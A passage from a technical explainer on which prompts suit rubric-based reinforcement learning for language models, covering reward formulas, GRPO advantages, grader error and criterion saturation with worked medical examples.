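# Which Prompts Suit Rubric-Based Reward Training for Language Models

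## How a rubric becomes a reward, and where the prompt comes in

Rubric-based reward training is a form of reinforcement learning for large language models. The model answers a prompt several times, a grader (usually a second language model) scores each answer against a written list of criteria, and an algorithm adjusts the model to make answers like the higher-scoring ones more likely. Developers use it for work that no program can mark, such as medical advice, scientific explanation or prose. A closely related method, training with verifiable rewards, uses a program to compare the final answer with a known solution or run code against tests. Wolfe, in *Rubric-Based Rewards for RL*, credits verifiable rewards with most of the recent progress in reasoning models. A rubric extends the same procedure to questions whose answers can be better or worse in several respects at once. It works better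 for some questions than others, so the results depend a good deal on which prompts a developer trains on.

A medical example from the training data for *Rubrics as Rewards* (Gunjal, Wang and colleagues, 2025), assembled at the data company Scale AI, shows the arithmetic. The prompt describes a 50-year-old man who weighs 65 kg and whose blood is dangerously acidic, with a pH of 7.05 and a base deficit of 40 milliequivalents (mEq) per litre. It asks how much sodium bicarbonate he should get in the first four hours. The usual formula multiplies base deficit by body weight by 0.3, which gives 780 mEq. The reference answer recommends only about 150 mEq to begin with, because rapid overcorrection is also risky.

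The full rubric has seven criteria, but four are enough for this example. Suppose answer A applies the formula and recommends the whole 780 mEq. Answer B does the same calculation but recommends 150 mEq and explains why the first dose should be less than the full amount. Neither answer comments on what the base deficit indicates.

| Criterion | Weight | Answer A | Answer B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Applies the formula for the bicarbonate requirement | 5 | met | met |
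| Recommends about 150 mEq over four hours | 5 | not met | met |
| Explains why the first dose is only a partial correction | 4 | not met | met |
| Notes that the base deficit points to severe acidosis | 2 | not met | not met |

The weights add up to 16 points. Answer A earns 5 of those points, a reward of 0.31, and answer B earns 14, a reward of 0.88.

The list is the rubric, and each line of it is a criterion. The grader judges the answers; papers also call it a "judge" or "verifier". The policy is the model being trained, as it stands after the latest update. A rollout is an answer the policy produces during training, and the rollouts for one prompt form a rollout group. If A and B were the whole group, the first criterion would be saturated, meaning every rollout meets it, and the last would be unreachable, meaning none does. The two middle criteria account for the entire gap between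 0.31 and 0.88.

### From criteria to a number

In general form, the reward for an answer $y$ to a prompt $x$ is the weighted share of criteria that the answer meets:

$$r(x,y)=\frac{\sum_{j=1}^{k} w_j\,c_j(x,y)}{\sum_{j=1}^{k} w_j}$$

Here $k$ is the number of criteria, $w_j$ is the weight of criterion $j$, and $c_j(x,y)$ is 1 if the answer meets that criterion and 0 if not. Dividing by the total weight keeps rewards comparable between prompts with long and short rubrics. For training, Gunjal and colleagues replaced the fine-grained weights with four fixed values: 1.0 for essential criteria, 0.7 for important ones, 0.3 for optional ones and 0.9 for pitfalls. Pitfalls are common mistakes, and they worded these criteria positively so that avoiding the mistake earns credit. With those values, answer A would get 0.33 and answer B 0.90. *RubricArmor* (2026) uses equal weights, which would give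 0.25 and 0.75. *ActReview* (2026), on training models to write peer reviews, has the grader score each criterion from 1 to 5 before weighting, so an answer can earn partial credit on a criterion.

A weighted sum discards information about which criteria an answer met. Suppose a third answer, C, says only to give 150 mEq over four hours. It meets only the dosing criterion and so gets 5/16, the same reward as answer A, which recommended five times the dose. *Rubric Rewards from Item Response Theory* (2026) makes this objection in general terms, and adds that fixed point values reflect how much a criterion should count, not how well it separates the current rollouts. It instead uses a statistical model from educational testing to estimate an answer's quality from the whole pattern of verdicts. With a small policy, Qwen3.5-4B, this method scored an average of 1.7 points higher than standard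 training across four datasets, so the loss from plain summing looks real but modest in that setting.

The other way to get a reward is to have the grader read the prompt, the answer and the entire rubric, then return one overall score. Gunjal and colleagues use a score from 1 to 10 and rescale it to between 0 and 1. This avoids summing scores and tuning weights, but makes it harder to tell which criterion lowered an answer's score. *Reward-Adaptive Co-Evolution of Policy and Rubric* (2026) also prefers a single score, because it avoids a separate call to the grader for every criterion.

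Both procedures are pointwise, meaning the grader scores each answer alone. In pairwise grading, the grader sees two answers to the same prompt and picks the better one. These verdicts must be converted into a number for each answer before most training algorithms can use them as rewards.

A verifiable reward is the special case with a single criterion. If $k=1$, $w_1=1$, and $c_1$ is a program that checks whether the answer matches the known solution, the formula returns 1 or 0. If the bicarbonate question had only the criterion about 150 mEq, A would get 0 while B and C would both get 1, even though one is a reasoned recommendation and the other a bare figure. *Rubric-Grounded Reinforcement Learning* (Bhattarai, Boureima and colleagues) describes what the extra criteria add as partial credit. The drawback is that grading may become less consistent, since a program applies an exact match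 the same way every time, but a language model that has to decide whether an answer "explains" something may not.

### What the first large test trained on

Gunjal and colleagues built two sets of prompts. The medical set has 20,166 prompts, of which half are on diagnosis, another 16% on treatment, and under 2% on medical ethics. The science set has 20,625, more than half of them on general chemistry, quantum mechanics, physical chemistry and statistical mechanics. The questions average about 50 words and come from existing collections of reasoning problems. GPT-4o wrote the medical rubrics and o3-mini the scientific ones, both using reference answers. The average rubric has 7.5 criteria.

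These prompts resemble exam questions more than ordinary conversation. Most have something close to a correct answer, and the rubric largely breaks that answer into parts. That makes them a favourable case for the method, which Gunjal and colleagues say still needs testing on tasks such as open-ended dialogue.

The policy was Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, and GPT-4o-mini graded its answers during training. The most important baseline is a policy whose grader scored answers from 1 to 10 without a rubric. Compared with that baseline, training on a single overall score from a grader that had seen the rubric brought relative gains of up to 31% on HealthBench, a set of 5,000 clinical conversations with rubrics written by physicians, and 7% on GPQA-Diamond, a multiple-choice science test. The GPQA-Diamond gain is in one respect more reassuring, because GPT-4o-mini graded the HealthBench answers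 as well as the training answers, while a multiple-choice test leaves little room for a grader's preferences to affect the score.

A further experiment, with about 3,500 HealthBench prompts for training and 1,000 others for testing, helps show where the gain comes from. Training with the plain score produced a policy that reached 23.9%. A grader that compared each answer with a reference answer, but had no rubric, raised this to 31.7%. Rubrics written by a model gave 32.0% when the model had not seen the reference answer and 35.9% when it had, while the physicians' own rubrics gave 34.8%. Gunjal and colleagues say that even their weakest rubric variant significantly surpasses grading by reference answer, but a margin of 0.3 points hardly supports that. Much of the benefit seems to come from giving the grader a description of what a good answer to the particular question contains, whether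 as a reference answer or as a rubric. Scale AI's *rubrics as rewards*, a summary of the paper's first version, reports 0.2489 for the plain score and 0.3194 for the rubric on the same benchmark, a relative gain of 28%, so the effect stayed roughly the same size after revision.

How much the rubric helps also depends on the grader. In a comparison on the medical prompts, the rubric raised the trained policy's score from 22.0% to 26.7% with the small Qwen-7B-Instruct as grader, from 25.3% to 27.9% with GPT-4o-mini, and only from 24.9% to 25.0% with Qwen-14B-Instruct.

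### From rewards to a training update

That study, like most of the work on rubrics since, uses group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced for mathematics. The older standard method, proximal policy optimization, trains a second network alongside the policy, typically about as large, to estimate how much reward to expect. GRPO drops that network. It samples several answers to the same question and compares each answer's reward with the group's average.

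It works as follows. The policy produces $G$ rollouts for one prompt, and each gets a reward. The algorithm subtracts the group's mean reward from each and divides by the group's standard deviation, a measure of how widely the rewards spread. The result is the rollout's advantage:

$$A_i=\frac{r_i-\operatorname{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}{\operatorname{std}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}$$

An update then makes every token (a word or piece of a word) somewhat more probable if its rollout had a positive advantage, and somewhat less probable if the advantage was negative. A clipping rule limits how much one update can change these probabilities, and a penalty discourages drift from a reference copy of the policy. *DeepSeekMath* used 64 rollouts per question, while Gunjal and colleagues used 16. The *DeepSeekMath* training raised a 7-billion-parameter model from 82.9% to 88.2% on the school-mathematics test GSM8K,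 and from 46.8% to 51.7% on the harder MATH.

In the example of the patient with acidosis, suppose the group has four rollouts: A, B, C and a new answer D, which applies the formula and names the right dose but explains nothing. Their rewards are 0.31, 0.88, 0.31 and 0.63. The mean is 0.53 and the standard deviation is 0.24, so the advantages are −0.93, +1.46, −0.93 and +0.40. Training pushes the policy strongly towards B and mildly towards D. It pushes the policy away from A and C equally, even though C had the dose right, because the rubric gave them the same total. Whether a criterion is saturated depends on which rollouts are in the group. The formula criterion was saturated with only A and B, but it no longer is, because C skips the calculation.

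D's advantage is positive only because its reward is above the group's mean. In a group with three answers as good as B, the same text with the same reward of 0.63 would have a negative advantage, and training would make it less likely. The pattern is simpler with a verifiable reward. Hugging Face's course material gives an example with eight answers to an arithmetic problem, four right and four wrong. The mean reward is 0.5 and the sample standard deviation is 0.53, so every right answer gets an advantage of +0.94 and every wrong one gets −0.94. If all eight had scored the same, every advantage would be zero and the model would learn nothing from the prompt.

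Later methods alter these details. *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* compares two well-known variants. Dr. GRPO omits the division by the standard deviation, and DAPO discards groups whose standard deviation is zero. *MetaRubric* (2026) adds a small constant to the denominator to avoid dividing by zero. It also enlarges the group by combining eight rollouts for a prompt with eight for a counterfactual version of that prompt, and scores each rollout with its own prompt's rubric.

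### From fixed principles to criteria for each prompt

*From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (Chen, Han and colleagues, 2026) traces rubrics to educational measurement. That field distinguishes holistic rubrics, which give one overall judgement, from analytic ones, which score several dimensions separately. Yes-or-no criteria like those in the table above are finer still, and Chen and colleagues call them atomic.

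One early approach to training language models used written principles that applied to every prompt. Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022), in *Constitutional AI*, used about ten of them to make an assistant less harmful. The assistant generated two answers to each prompt from a collection designed to provoke harmful replies, and a language model chose the better answer according to a principle. To turn these pairwise choices into a numerical reward, Bai and colleagues trained a preference model on them and used its scores. A short common list was enough because the language model was always judging, in some form, which of two replies did less harm.

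Medical questions share no such single issue. A rule that answers should be accurate applies to the bicarbonate question, but it leaves the grader to work out the dose. Wolfe describes the move to criteria for each prompt as gradual, with no one paper behind it. As an example from evaluation, Wolfe points to HealthBench, for which physicians wrote a rubric for each conversation. Shan and Shao (2026), in *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models*, treat a fixed list of principles as a distribution over possible criteria before anyone has seen the prompt, $P(\mathcal{R})$, and a rubric for one prompt as coming from the distribution after seeing it, $P(\mathcal{R}\mid x)$.

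Gunjal and colleagues also trained one policy with a fixed list of four general criteria for every prompt (accuracy, completeness, concision and practical usefulness). It did worse than the policies trained with rubrics for each question. They explain that general criteria miss the specific requirements of a prompt and the mistakes people typically make on it. Writing "about 150 mEq" into the rubric lets even a weak grader check for that figure without already knowing it.

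### What a prompt has to supply

The advantage formula has no term for the prompt, but the prompt determines nearly everything that enters it: which answers the policy gives, which criteria a rubric can usefully include, and how hard the answers are to grade. A prompt must meet three conditions to be discriminative, meaning that the current policy's rollouts differ in quality and the grader's scores reflect the difference.

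The rollouts for a prompt have to differ in quality. A competent model asked for the normal pH of human blood will give the same correct figure sixteen times, so there is no better answer for a rubric to reward. A model may make sixteen equally useless attempts at a question far beyond its ability. Because the policy changes during training, a prompt can start or stop producing rollouts of varying quality.

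The criteria have to capture the difference between responses. A and C differed on the dose, which a doctor would care about most, but the four criteria gave them equal totals. A heavier weight on the dose would have separated them. That fix is easy for the bicarbonate question because the rubric can state the correct figure. A request for a poem about autumn has no comparable figure, and someone writing criteria for it may list only qualities that every competent poem already has.

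The grader also has to apply the criteria reliably. Wolfe lists known weaknesses of language models as graders, including a bias toward long answers, a tendency to return the same middling score, and trouble with questions they could not answer themselves. Rubrics help. Gunjal and colleagues took about 3,000 answers that clinicians had approved, had a model write a worse version of each, and checked how often graders of various sizes scored the approved one higher. Every grader did better with the rubric, and the smallest improved the most. But a deliberately spoiled answer is easier to spot than the weaker of two rollouts from one policy. When the grader cannot tell such rollouts apart but scores them differently anyway, GRPO reinforces the ones that scored higher by chance.

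## When a prompt yields a learning signal: the mathematics

Simple arithmetic is mostly enough to work out when a prompt is discriminative and how much a grader's mistakes distort what the policy learns from it.

### Why a unanimous criterion drops out

Let $c_{ij}$ be the verdict on rollout $i$ for criterion $j$ (1 or 0), $\bar c_j$ the share of the group that meets the criterion, and $W$ the sum of all the weights. Subtracting the group's mean reward from one rollout's reward gives

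$$r_i-\bar r=\frac{1}{W}\sum_j w_j\,(c_{ij}-\bar c_j)$$

If every rollout meets criterion $j$, then $c_{ij}$ and $\bar c_j$ are both 1, and if no rollout meets it, both are 0. Either way $c_{ij} - \bar c_j$ is zero, so giving the criterion a larger weight doesn't change its term. The weight still counts towards $W$, but $W$ scales the reward's deviation from the group mean and the standard deviation by the same factor, so it cancels when GRPO divides the first by the second.

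Answers A, B and D from the bicarbonate example all apply the formula. Their rewards are 0.31, 0.88 and 0.63, and their advantages are −1.27, +1.18 and +0.09. Raising the weight of the formula criterion from 5 to 50 increases the rewards to 0.82, 0.97 and 0.90 but leaves the advantages unchanged. *RuACT* (2026) found that about 61% of the criteria it tracked during one medical training run were saturated or unreachable. It concludes that reweighting can shift influence among criteria on which the answers differ, but cannot make a criterion informative if every answer gets the same result on it.

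The cancellation is very slightly inexact in many implementations because they add a small constant to the denominator. Without the division, as in Dr. GRPO, $W$ does not cancel, and the heavier formula criterion would shrink all three deviations to about a quarter of their size, so a saturated criterion with a large weight weakens the signal from the others. A group with zero advantages can still change the policy a little because the penalty for drifting from the reference policy remains, as *Are Verifier Errors Independent Within a GRPO Group?* (2026) points out.

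*CompoWorld* (2026), on training general-purpose agents, applies the same decomposition to the training update. Each criterion contributes its own term, and all the terms share one standard deviation. The method gives more weight to criteria that fewer rollouts meet, which directs the update towards what the policy still gets wrong. But a criterion that every rollout fails contributes nothing, whatever its weight.

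Differences between rollouts can also cancel out across criteria. Suppose a rubric for a short story gives equal weight to spare prose and rich description, and some rollouts satisfy only the first criterion while the rest satisfy only the second. Every story then scores 0.5, so every advantage is zero.

### How often a group comes out uniform

The calculations in this part and the next are illustrative, not measurements. They assume a rubric with a single yes-or-no criterion. Each of the policy's $G$ rollouts independently meets this criterion with probability $p$, the pass rate. The first calculations also assume that the grader makes no mistakes.

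All $G$ rollouts pass with probability $p^G$ and all fail with probability $(1-p)^G$, so the chance of a uniform group is

$$P(\text{uniform})=p^G+(1-p)^G$$

With eight rollouts, the probability that all of them get the same result is 0.8% when $p=0.5$ and 43% when $p=0.9$. A policy that meets the criterion nine times in ten can still improve, but over two fifths of its groups will contain no failure to learn from. Doubling the group to 16 rollouts reduces that share to 19%, but also doubles the amount of generation and grading.

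Independence is a reasonable assumption for rollouts, since the policy samples each one separately from the same prompt. Using the average pass rate of a whole training set in the formula is less safe. If half the prompts have a pass rate of 0.9 and the other half 0.1, the average is 0.5, for which the formula predicts under 1% uniform groups, but the true share is 43%. *Are Verifier Errors Independent Within a GRPO Group?* compares the observed rate with the formula's prediction from an average pass rate, and for this sort of reason treats the gap as descriptive only.

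A longer rubric makes a completely flat group much less likely. With seven independent criteria, each at a pass rate of 0.9, all seven would be unanimous in only 0.3% of groups. The true figure would be higher because real criteria are not independent (a careful answer tends to meet several at once), but rubrics still have an advantage here over a single check. However, the whole spread in a group's scores may come from one verdict on one minor criterion.

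### What grader error does to the spread

Now let the grader return the wrong verdict with probability $e$, equally often in both directions and regardless of anything else about the answer. A rollout gets a passing verdict either because it passes and the grader is right, or because it fails and the grader is wrong. The observed pass rate is therefore

$$q=p(1-e)+(1-p)e=e+(1-2e)p$$

The covariance between the truth and the verdict works out at $(1-2e)\,p(1-p)$. Squaring it and dividing by the variances of the two gives their squared correlation, which is the share of the variation in verdicts that real differences account for:

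$$\rho^2=\frac{(1-2e)^2\,p(1-p)}{q(1-q)}$$

The table gives values for a group of eight. The last two columns assume that the grader errs one time in ten.

| True pass rate | Uniform groups, perfect grader | Squared correlation | Share of "not met" verdicts that are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.8% | 0.64 | 10% |
| 0.80 | 17% | 0.53 | 31% |
| 0.90 | 43% | 0.39 | 50% |
| 0.95 | 66% | 0.25 | 68% |
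| 0.99 | 92% | 0.07 | 92% |

The grader is equally accurate in every row, but the number of real failures varies. At a pass rate of 0.95, a group of eight contains an average of 0.4 real failures and about 0.8 good answers that the grader wrongly fails.

In the extreme case, every rollout truly passes. A perfect grader would then produce a uniform group. With a 10% error rate, all eight verdicts agree in only 43% of groups, and the spread in the other 57% comes entirely from grading errors. A developer who tracked signal by counting uniform groups would conclude that the worse grader gave more signal. DAPO's filter discards the uniform groups and keeps the 57%, so it would not help.

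Dividing by the standard deviation then enlarges the mistake. Suppose the grader wrongly fails one of eight good answers. The seven others get an advantage of +0.38 and the failed one gets −2.65, whereas in a group with four real passes and four real failures every advantage is +1 or −1. Giving the criterion a small weight doesn't prevent this. If it is worth 1 point of 16 and all eight answers meet every other criterion, the rewards are 1.00 and 0.94 instead of 1 and 0, but the advantages are still +0.38 and −2.65. A spread in scores is therefore necessary but not sufficient for the policy to learn anything from a prompt.

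The 10% error rate is a convenient assumption. *Rubric Rewards from Item Response Theory* reports how consistently a strong grader, GPT-5.5, judged the same answers against the same criteria. Across three runs on each of three medical and scientific datasets, any two of its verdicts agreed 94.9% of the time on average. If every disagreement were a random slip, the error rate would be about 3%, enough to create a false spread in about a fifth of the groups where every rollout passes. This estimate leaves out any mistakes the grader makes every time, because repeated grading cannot reveal them.

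#### Random errors and consistent ones

These figures describe single groups, and training averages over thousands of them. If the errors really are random, each good answer is as likely as any other to be the unlucky one, and the mistaken pushes tend to cancel. *Rate or Fate?* (2026) shows this for binary rewards. The expected difference in advantage between a good rollout and a bad one is

$$\mathbb{E}[A\mid\text{good}]-\mathbb{E}[A\mid\text{bad}]=\frac{J}{\sqrt{q(1-q)}},\qquad J=1-\delta_{FP}-\delta_{FN}$$

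where $\delta_{FP}$ is the rate at which the grader passes bad answers and $\delta_{FN}$ the rate at which it fails good ones. With equal error rates, $J=1-2e$. As long as $J$ is positive, training moves in the right direction on average. At zero it has no direction, and below zero it reinforces the wrong answers.

*An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) tested how much noise training can tolerate when the reward comes from unit tests on code. The policy's mean test reward peaked at 0.892 with both error rates at 5%, 0.899 at 15%, and 0.869 at 30%. At 50%, the verdicts carry no information about correctness, so the peak of 0.781 serves as the baseline. Measured from there, training with 30% errors kept about four fifths of the gain achieved with 5% errors. The runs used one random seed, so the small differences mean little, but moderate random noise clearly did not ruin training.

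This is reassuring if a grader errs at random, but much less so if it reliably prefers long or confident answers, because those errors point the same way in every group and do not average out. *Checking the Checkers* (2026) draws on an idealized analysis in which GRPO raises the probability of success above that of the reference policy, and notes that the result holds for any binary reward. GRPO therefore amplifies whatever the grader accepts, including wrong answers that the grader consistently accepts.

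The same reasoning applies when the grader scores on a scale instead of answering yes or no. *Multi-Stakeholder LLM Alignment* (2026) models the observed score as the true score plus a normally distributed random error. Subtracting the group's mean observed score from a rollout's observed score gives the rollout's true difference from the mean, plus its own error, minus the group's average error. The advantage is more likely to have the right sign when the true difference is large compared with that noise.

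In a group of eight, a rollout whose true quality is one standard deviation above the group mean can still get a negative advantage because of grader error. This happens 1.6% of the time when the true spread in quality is twice the grader's typical error, 14% when the two are equal, and 30% when the spread is half the error. Most rollouts are closer to the mean, so their advantages have the wrong sign more often. The same grader can therefore be good enough for a prompt on which the policy's answers differ widely in quality and nearly useless for one on which they are all about equally good.

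### Accurate rewards that teach slowly

Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025) showed in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* that a more accurate grader is not enough on its own to solve the problem. They studied reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which a reward model (a network trained on people's preferences) scores the answers. The core of their argument applies to any fixed function that gives answers a bounded score, including a rubric with a consistent grader.

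They define accuracy as the share of answer pairs that the reward model ranks in the right order. Reward variance is the variance of its scores over answers that the current policy would actually produce to a given prompt. It equals half the expected squared difference between the scores of two such answers:

$$\operatorname{Var}_{y\sim\pi}[r(x,y)]=\tfrac12\,\mathbb{E}_{y,y'\sim\pi}\big[(r(x,y)-r(x,y'))^2\big]$$

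A reward model's accuracy depends only on the order of its scores, while their variance depends on how far apart they are. A model that ranks every pair of answers correctly has perfect accuracy, but if it gives the likely answers scores of 0.700, 0.701 and 0.702, the variance is close to zero.

The main theorem puts a lower limit on how long training takes to raise the expected reward by a fixed amount. That time grows at least as fast as

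$$\Big(\mathbb{E}_{x}\big[\operatorname{Var}_{y\sim\pi_0}[r(x,y)]\big]\Big)^{-1/3}$$

where $\pi_0$ is the policy at the start and the average runs over the training prompts. The proof builds on an earlier result that the gradient of the expected reward shrinks with the reward variance. By itself this would allow the gradient to start small and then grow quickly. Razin and colleagues show that the higher derivatives shrink as well, so the policy begins on a plateau and cannot leave it fast.

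Because the variance is an average over prompts, the choice of prompts directly affects the minimum training time. If seven of every eight prompts had zero variance and the rest were unchanged, the average variance would fall to an eighth of its previous value. The minimum training time would only double, because it is inversely proportional to the cube root of the variance. But this is a lower limit, so actual training could slow down much more.

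Two further theorems use a simplified policy with a separate parameter for every possible answer. One shows that training can be arbitrarily slow with a perfectly accurate reward model and fast with an almost completely inaccurate one. The inaccurate model ranks nearly everything wrongly but scores one very good answer far above the rest, and the speed of training depends on the policy's initial probability of producing that answer. The other theorem shows that the best reward model for one policy can be nearly useless for another, because the second policy almost never produces the answers that the reward model separates. For rubrics, this means that a criterion can distinguish between one model's answers but not another's, because the other model almost never or almost always meets it.

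Razin and colleagues trained Pythia-2.8B, a small open model, using an existing high-quality reward model as the "ground truth" in place of human judgement. They trained five imperfect reward models and built a sixth by compressing the ground-truth scores into a narrower range without changing their order. The sixth ranked every pair of answers correctly but had a variance of only 0.11. The imperfect model with the highest variance, 0.63, ranked only 66% of the policy's own answer pairs correctly. Yet the policy trained with the sixth model improved considerably more slowly than the one trained with this imperfect model, even when measured by the ground truth. For the first couple of epochs (passes through the training prompts), training with an imperfect reward model even worked better than training with the ground truth itself.

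After one epoch, reward variance had a correlation of 0.98 with the rise in the reward used for training and 0.83 with the rise in the ground-truth reward. An average of variance and accuracy correlated more strongly with the ground-truth rise, at 0.94. Correlations over so few reward models are rough, but the pattern fits the theory. With longer training, the ground-truth reward levelled off sooner under the imperfect reward models and could fall, which shows the danger of relying on variance alone. In a separate comparison of public reward models, the one with the greatest variance produced the biggest rise in its own scores, but the ground-truth reward did not rise to match because the model was inaccurate.

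This is hard to carry over to GRPO because the main experiments used REINFORCE leave-one-out (RLOO), which compares each rollout with the average of the others but does not divide by the standard deviation. GRPO does divide by it, so scores of 0.700, 0.701 and 0.702 produce advantages as large as those from 0.2, 0.5 and 0.8. This should reduce some of the slowness when the small differences are real, but it amplifies them just as much when they come from the grader's inconsistency.

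### Weighting criteria by what they reveal

If a criterion's usefulness depends on how the current rollouts fare on it, a developer could let the rollouts influence how much each verdict counts. Rubric Response Theory, the method in *Rubric Rewards from Item Response Theory*, does this by treating a rubric as an exam. Each rollout has an unknown quality $z_i$. Each criterion has a difficulty $b_j$, the quality at which a rollout has an even chance of meeting it, and a discrimination $a_j$, which determines how sharply that chance rises with quality:

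$$P_{ij}=\Phi\big(a_j(z_i-b_j)\big)$$

Here $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. A small network predicts $a_j$ and $b_j$ from the text of the prompt and criterion, and each training step updates the network with the latest verdicts. The reward is the most likely value of $z_i$, given the verdicts and a starting assumption that most rollouts are near average.

This can break the tie between answers A and C to the bicarbonate question. If naming the dose is the harder criterion, C gets the higher reward. If applying the formula is harder, A gets it, even though its dose is excessive. The method measures how informative a verdict is about general quality, not how much a requirement matters to a patient.

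How much a verdict can be expected to reveal, before anyone grades the answer, is its Fisher information:

$$I_j(z_i)=a_j^2\,\frac{\phi(u_{ij})^2}{P_{ij}(1-P_{ij})},\qquad u_{ij}=a_j(z_i-b_j)$$

where $\phi$ is the normal density. It is greatest when the chance of passing is exactly one half. At a 90% chance it falls to 54% of that maximum, and at 99% to 11%. An unexpected verdict can still be very informative once it arrives. When a rollout has a 10% chance of meeting a criterion, a pass shifts the estimate nine times as strongly as a failure. A consequence is that, once criteria differ in difficulty or discrimination, no fixed set of points extracts the most information at every level of quality.

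This method is also an exception to the cancellation argument. Its reward is not a sum, so a unanimous verdict can move the estimates of different rollouts by different amounts and change the gaps between them. But rollouts with identical verdicts still get identical rewards, so the group remains flat if every criterion is unanimous.

The 1.7-point gain with Qwen3.5-4B did not appear with two other models. The method scored 0.2 points below ordinary GRPO with Qwen3.5-2B and 0.1 above it with Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, with one training run per condition. The method looks more clearly useful for saving money. When the grader judged only half the criteria, chosen for their expected information, the average score stayed within 0.1 points of ordinary GRPO with the full rubric. When half the criteria were chosen at random, ordinary GRPO's average score fell by 2.3 points.

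The same study deliberately corrupted verdicts and compared the resulting advantages with the clean ones. When errors were confined to 30% of the criteria and responses were scored by a plain count of criteria met, the lowest corruption level tested cut the cosine similarity from 100% to 69% on medical prompts. Rubric Response Theory kept it at 72% under the same errors, but did slightly worse than the plain count when the errors favoured longer answers. The theory assumes that all the criteria reflect one underlying quality, so it cannot detect a bias that affects them all together. The same assumption makes it a poor fit for rubrics whose criteria conflict, such as those that reward both spare prose and rich description.

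### Is middle difficulty the best choice?

The arithmetic so far favours prompts of middle difficulty. At a pass rate of one half, uniform groups are rarest, verdicts follow the truth most closely, and Fisher information is highest. Heckel, Soltanolkotabi and Thramboulidis (2026), in *Asymmetric Prompt Weighting for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, give a reason to weight harder prompts more heavily. Their theory and experiments concern answers that a program marks right or wrong.

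For such rewards, a prompt's contribution to the update is a direction, from its wrong answers towards its right ones, multiplied by a weight that depends only on the pass rate $p$. The weight is proportional to $p(1-p)$ in RLOO and is $\sqrt{p(1-p)}$ in GRPO. Both weights are largest at $p = 1/2$. When one rollout in 16 succeeds, the prompt gets 23% of the maximum weight in RLOO and 48% in GRPO, so GRPO already downweights hard prompts less than RLOO does.

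Heckel and colleagues then ask which weighting raises the pass rate fastest. In their idealized model the pass rate changes as

$$\frac{dp}{dt}=\frac{1}{\beta}\,p(1-p)\,\omega(p)$$

where $\omega$ is the factor a developer can choose and $\beta$ limits the size of each update. With a fixed total of $\omega$ to spend between the starting and target pass rates, the fastest choice is $\omega\propto 1/\sqrt{p(1-p)}$, which is GRPO's own weighting. This counts the cost in updates, however. A prompt that the policy solves 2% of the time yields no success at all in 72% of groups of 16, and generating those groups also takes time. If the cost of an update rises in proportion to $1/p$, the best choice becomes $\omega\propto 1/(p\sqrt{1-p})$. The resulting weight on a prompt is $\sqrt{1-p}$, which is greatest for the hardest prompts.

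In the experiments, the choice of weighting mattered where the theory predicts it should. Qwen2.5-3B, starting from about 2.5% on arithmetic puzzles, reached about 80% with the weightings that favoured hard prompts and 74% with GRPO or RLOO. The methods performed similarly until about 74%, after which only the weightings that favoured hard prompts continued to improve, on the hard prompts that remained. For models that already reasoned fairly well, starting at 30% to 40% on mathematics problems, the weighting made no noticeable difference. *Checking the Checkers* cites another reason to favour harder prompts, a finding that group-relative advantages are systematically too low on hard prompts and too high on easy ones.

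This result is hard to apply to rubric rewards. With a single right-or-wrong reward, the average score fixes the spread, so an average of one half guarantees a mixed group, but rubric scores can have a middling average and no spread. If every answer to the bicarbonate question applied the formula and named the dose but did nothing else, each would score 0.63, and the prompt would look moderately difficult while giving the model nothing to learn from. The rule about middle difficulty makes sense only for individual criteria or for the measured spread of the total. Heckel and colleagues suggest using the average reward in place of the pass rate when rewards are not binary, but they did not test this.

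Grader error is the other obstacle. The pattern in the error table reverses for hard criteria. With a true pass rate of 5% and a 10% error rate, 68% of the passing verdicts are wrong. Weighting hard prompts more heavily increases the influence of those verdicts. When one rollout in 16 passes, GRPO gives it an advantage of 3.9, while one of the weightings that did well on the puzzles gives it 15. The larger advantage is worthwhile if a program has confirmed the answer. With a language model as grader, it is easier to justify for a hard criterion such as "recommends about 150 mEq", which the grader can check against the text, than for one such as "has an original central image".

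## How often criteria separate answers in real training runs

The most detailed counts of unanimous verdicts in real training runs come from *RuACT*, which followed the small model Qwen3-4B through 200 steps of ordinary GRPO on the medical prompts that Gunjal and colleagues assembled. Each step used 64 prompts with eight rollouts per prompt, and a larger model, Qwen3-32B, gave every rollout a yes-or-no verdict on every criterion.

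The run produced 12,800 rollout groups and 122,768 observations, each of one criterion in one group. The criterion was unreachable in 25.19% of these observations and saturated in 35.69%. In the remaining 39%, some rollouts met it and others did not. The paper calls saturated and unreachable criteria inactive, and their combined share stayed at about 60% throughout the run. The policy probably saw no prompt twice, since the training set has 17,926 prompts, more than the number of groups. The steady share therefore reflects different prompts at different times, and a single prompt's criteria may well have changed state.

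The proportions were similar in models that had not yet had any rubric training. In *Not Every Rubric Teaches Equally*, Tyagi, Guo and colleagues (2026) tested two such models on 1,300 prompts, some medical and some involving images. They found 17–26% of criteria already saturated and 20–33% unreachable, including many important ones.

### Why a prompt can still teach when most of its criteria are inactive

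Almost every group in the Qwen3-4B run (99.06%) had at least one inactive criterion, and 75.06% had both a saturated and an unreachable one. On average, a group had 9.6 criteria, of which between three and four separated the rollouts. Only those criteria determine the advantage, because constant verdicts cancel out of it.

One of the paper's worked cases illustrates this with a question about how a patient's disease is inherited. The patient is a 39-year-old man with seizures, a swollen brain and an extremely high level of ammonia in his blood. Under the rubric, the answer should identify ornithine transcarbamylase (OTC) deficiency, which is X-linked recessive. For six of the ten criteria, the table shows how many of the eight rollouts met each one. The last column is for the paper's proposed method, described below.

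| Criterion | Untrained | After GRPO | After the proposed method |
|---|---|---|---|
| States that inheritance is X-linked recessive | 0 | 6 | 8 |
| Connects the symptoms to OTC deficiency | 0 | 5 | 8 |
| Links the laboratory findings to a urea cycle disorder | 8 | 8 | 8 |
| Describes the significance of the brain swelling | 2 | 7 | 8 |
| Mentions the role of low arginine | 3 | 7 | 8 |
| Explains why males are more susceptible | 1 | 6 | 8 |

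For the untrained model, five of the full ten criteria were unreachable and one was saturated. The other four would still have given the rollouts different rewards, but no rollout answered the question correctly, so an update on this group would have favoured wrong answers that discussed brain swelling or arginine. A prompt's scores can therefore vary across rollouts without giving any direct signal about whether the question was answered correctly.

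With ordinary GRPO, six of eight rollouts nevertheless gave the right inheritance pattern. Practice on related prompts could plausibly explain this, but the paper doesn't isolate the cause.

### Groups with no spread at all

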